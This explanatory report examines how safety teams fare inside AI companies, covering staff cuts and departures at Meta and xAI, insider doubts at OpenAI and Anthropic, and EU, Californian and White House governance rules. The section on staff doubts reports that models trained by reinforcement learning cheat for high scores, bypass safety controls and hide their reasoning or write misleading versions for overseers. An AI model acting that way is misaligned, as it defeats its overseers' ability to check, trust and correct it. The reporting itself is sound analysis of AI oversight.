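Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of the members to teams that build AI products. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews that check new features of its apps for harm to privacy and to young people. In October, the company cut jobs in the department that carried out these reviews. Meta said that people would still review new and complicated questions. Different staff test Meta's AI models for catastrophic risks, so the cuts aren't direct evidence about that work.

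In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of real people, CNN reported that three members of the company's already small safety team had announced their departures in the preceding weeks. CNN's sources said that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had been unhappy about limits on the image generator. Half of xAI's original founders had also left by February, though the two most recent to leave, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, were not mainly safety researchers. Both posted friendly farewells, while Musk made it sound as if he had decided on their departure, according to Tech Brew.

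### Staff who doubt that the models can be released

By late 2026, doubts about safety had spread beyond the safety teams. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. It reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

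Their reasons were technical. Models trained by reinforcement learning have become better at cheating to get high scores, including by bypassing safety controls. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to deceive their overseers.

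Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The number of sources makes it unlikely that only a few disgruntled people have these concerns, but it doesn't show what share of staff agree. The two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason to talk to reporters than contented ones.

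One proposal under discussion is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. This could weaken safety teams, because much of their power has depended on launches. A model that a company never plans to launch doesn't need launch approval, yet the company's own staff may use it every day to write code and run experiments. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's review before staff use would partly fill this gap, provided it is as strict as the review before release.

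### What outside rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives the most detail about who should do what. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Companies that sign the safety chapter have to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: overseeing how the company manages them, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. This is essentially the three lines model with the board added on top. The company also has to give the people it assigns enough staff, money, information and computing power.

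The code describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be sufficient, in which a board committee handles oversight and the executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. A vice president of research and safety would not fit that description. OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, or by showing that a different arrangement works equally well. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules. The framework makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight in the EU, but its section on responsibilities does not name an individual executive for monitoring.

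California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers can still decide where safety staff sit in the organization and whom they report to.

The law's protection for employees may matter more to safety teams. A developer can't punish staff who manage critical risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports. Private evaluators such as METR aren't among the recipients the law names, so an employee who shares a concern with METR might have less protection than one who goes to the attorney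 general, even if the company has asked METR to investigate.

The White House accord of September 2026 asks AI companies to have internal safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. They have until 31 December to hire auditors and form the teams, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore have to set up their teams before they know what standards the teams should apply. A company that has spread its safety staff across research could probably meet the safety team requirement by grouping them under one team name. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that did only this would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

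### What outsiders cannot see

None of these companies regularly publishes how many safety staff it has or what share of its budget they receive. Outsiders also cannot tell how often OpenAI's leaders have rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. If they never have, the group may be very influential, or it may recommend only what it expects them to accept.

Similarly, OpenAI explained what it paused and why, but not who proposed the pauses or whether anybody resisted. The safety staff might have spent weeks demanding a pause, which would show that they have influence. Or the chief executive might have ordered one while they were still preparing their advice, which would show only that the chief executive was worried.

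OpenAI now lets any employee propose that it publish an incident in which a model misbehaved, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about publication. That is more openness than most industries offer. The process doesn't cover how managers handle safety advice, but the outside assessors could learn about that if their discussions with employees extend to it.

Press coverage is also uneven. Reporters follow OpenAI more closely than Meta or Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's employees seem to talk to them more. A company whose employees don't talk to reporters could have a better reputation even if its internal conflicts are worse.

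### Were these teams treated as blockers?

The best evidence that leaders saw a safety function as an obstacle comes from Meta and xAI. NPR reported that people inside Meta saw automating risk reviews as a win for product developers, who could release features faster. Meta was removing human reviewers partly because they took time. At xAI, if CNN's sources are right, Musk objected to the safeguards themselves. Three staff left xAI at around the same time, but none of them said publicly that Musk's attitude was the reason.

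Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the departures from his company by telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't suit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This suggests that his outlook clashed with that of some safety researchers. He may have listened to them less as a result, but the remark doesn't show that he found them obstructive.

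Superalignment looks more like a low-priority team than a blocker. It did long-term research and had no power to stop a product, and its leader complained about a lack of resources and attention. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment gave advice and explained the company's aims, and there is no public sign that either held up a launch. It is more reasonable to suspect that Preparedness lost influence because it was seen as a blocker, since it assessed models before release. The Financial Times' report describes a reorganisation meant to streamline the company before it sells shares, and a company might well want to streamline a team that slows releases. But no one has produced a case in which the team delayed a product and managers then retaliated.

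The October dismissals do not fit the idea of a blocker well under either side's account. OpenAI complained about confidential information, and the researchers said that they had put safety above the company's interests. Neither side described a refusal or a delay. If the researchers are right, they became unwelcome because of their contact with people outside the company, not because of a reputation for saying no, and being more helpful to product teams would not have solved that problem.
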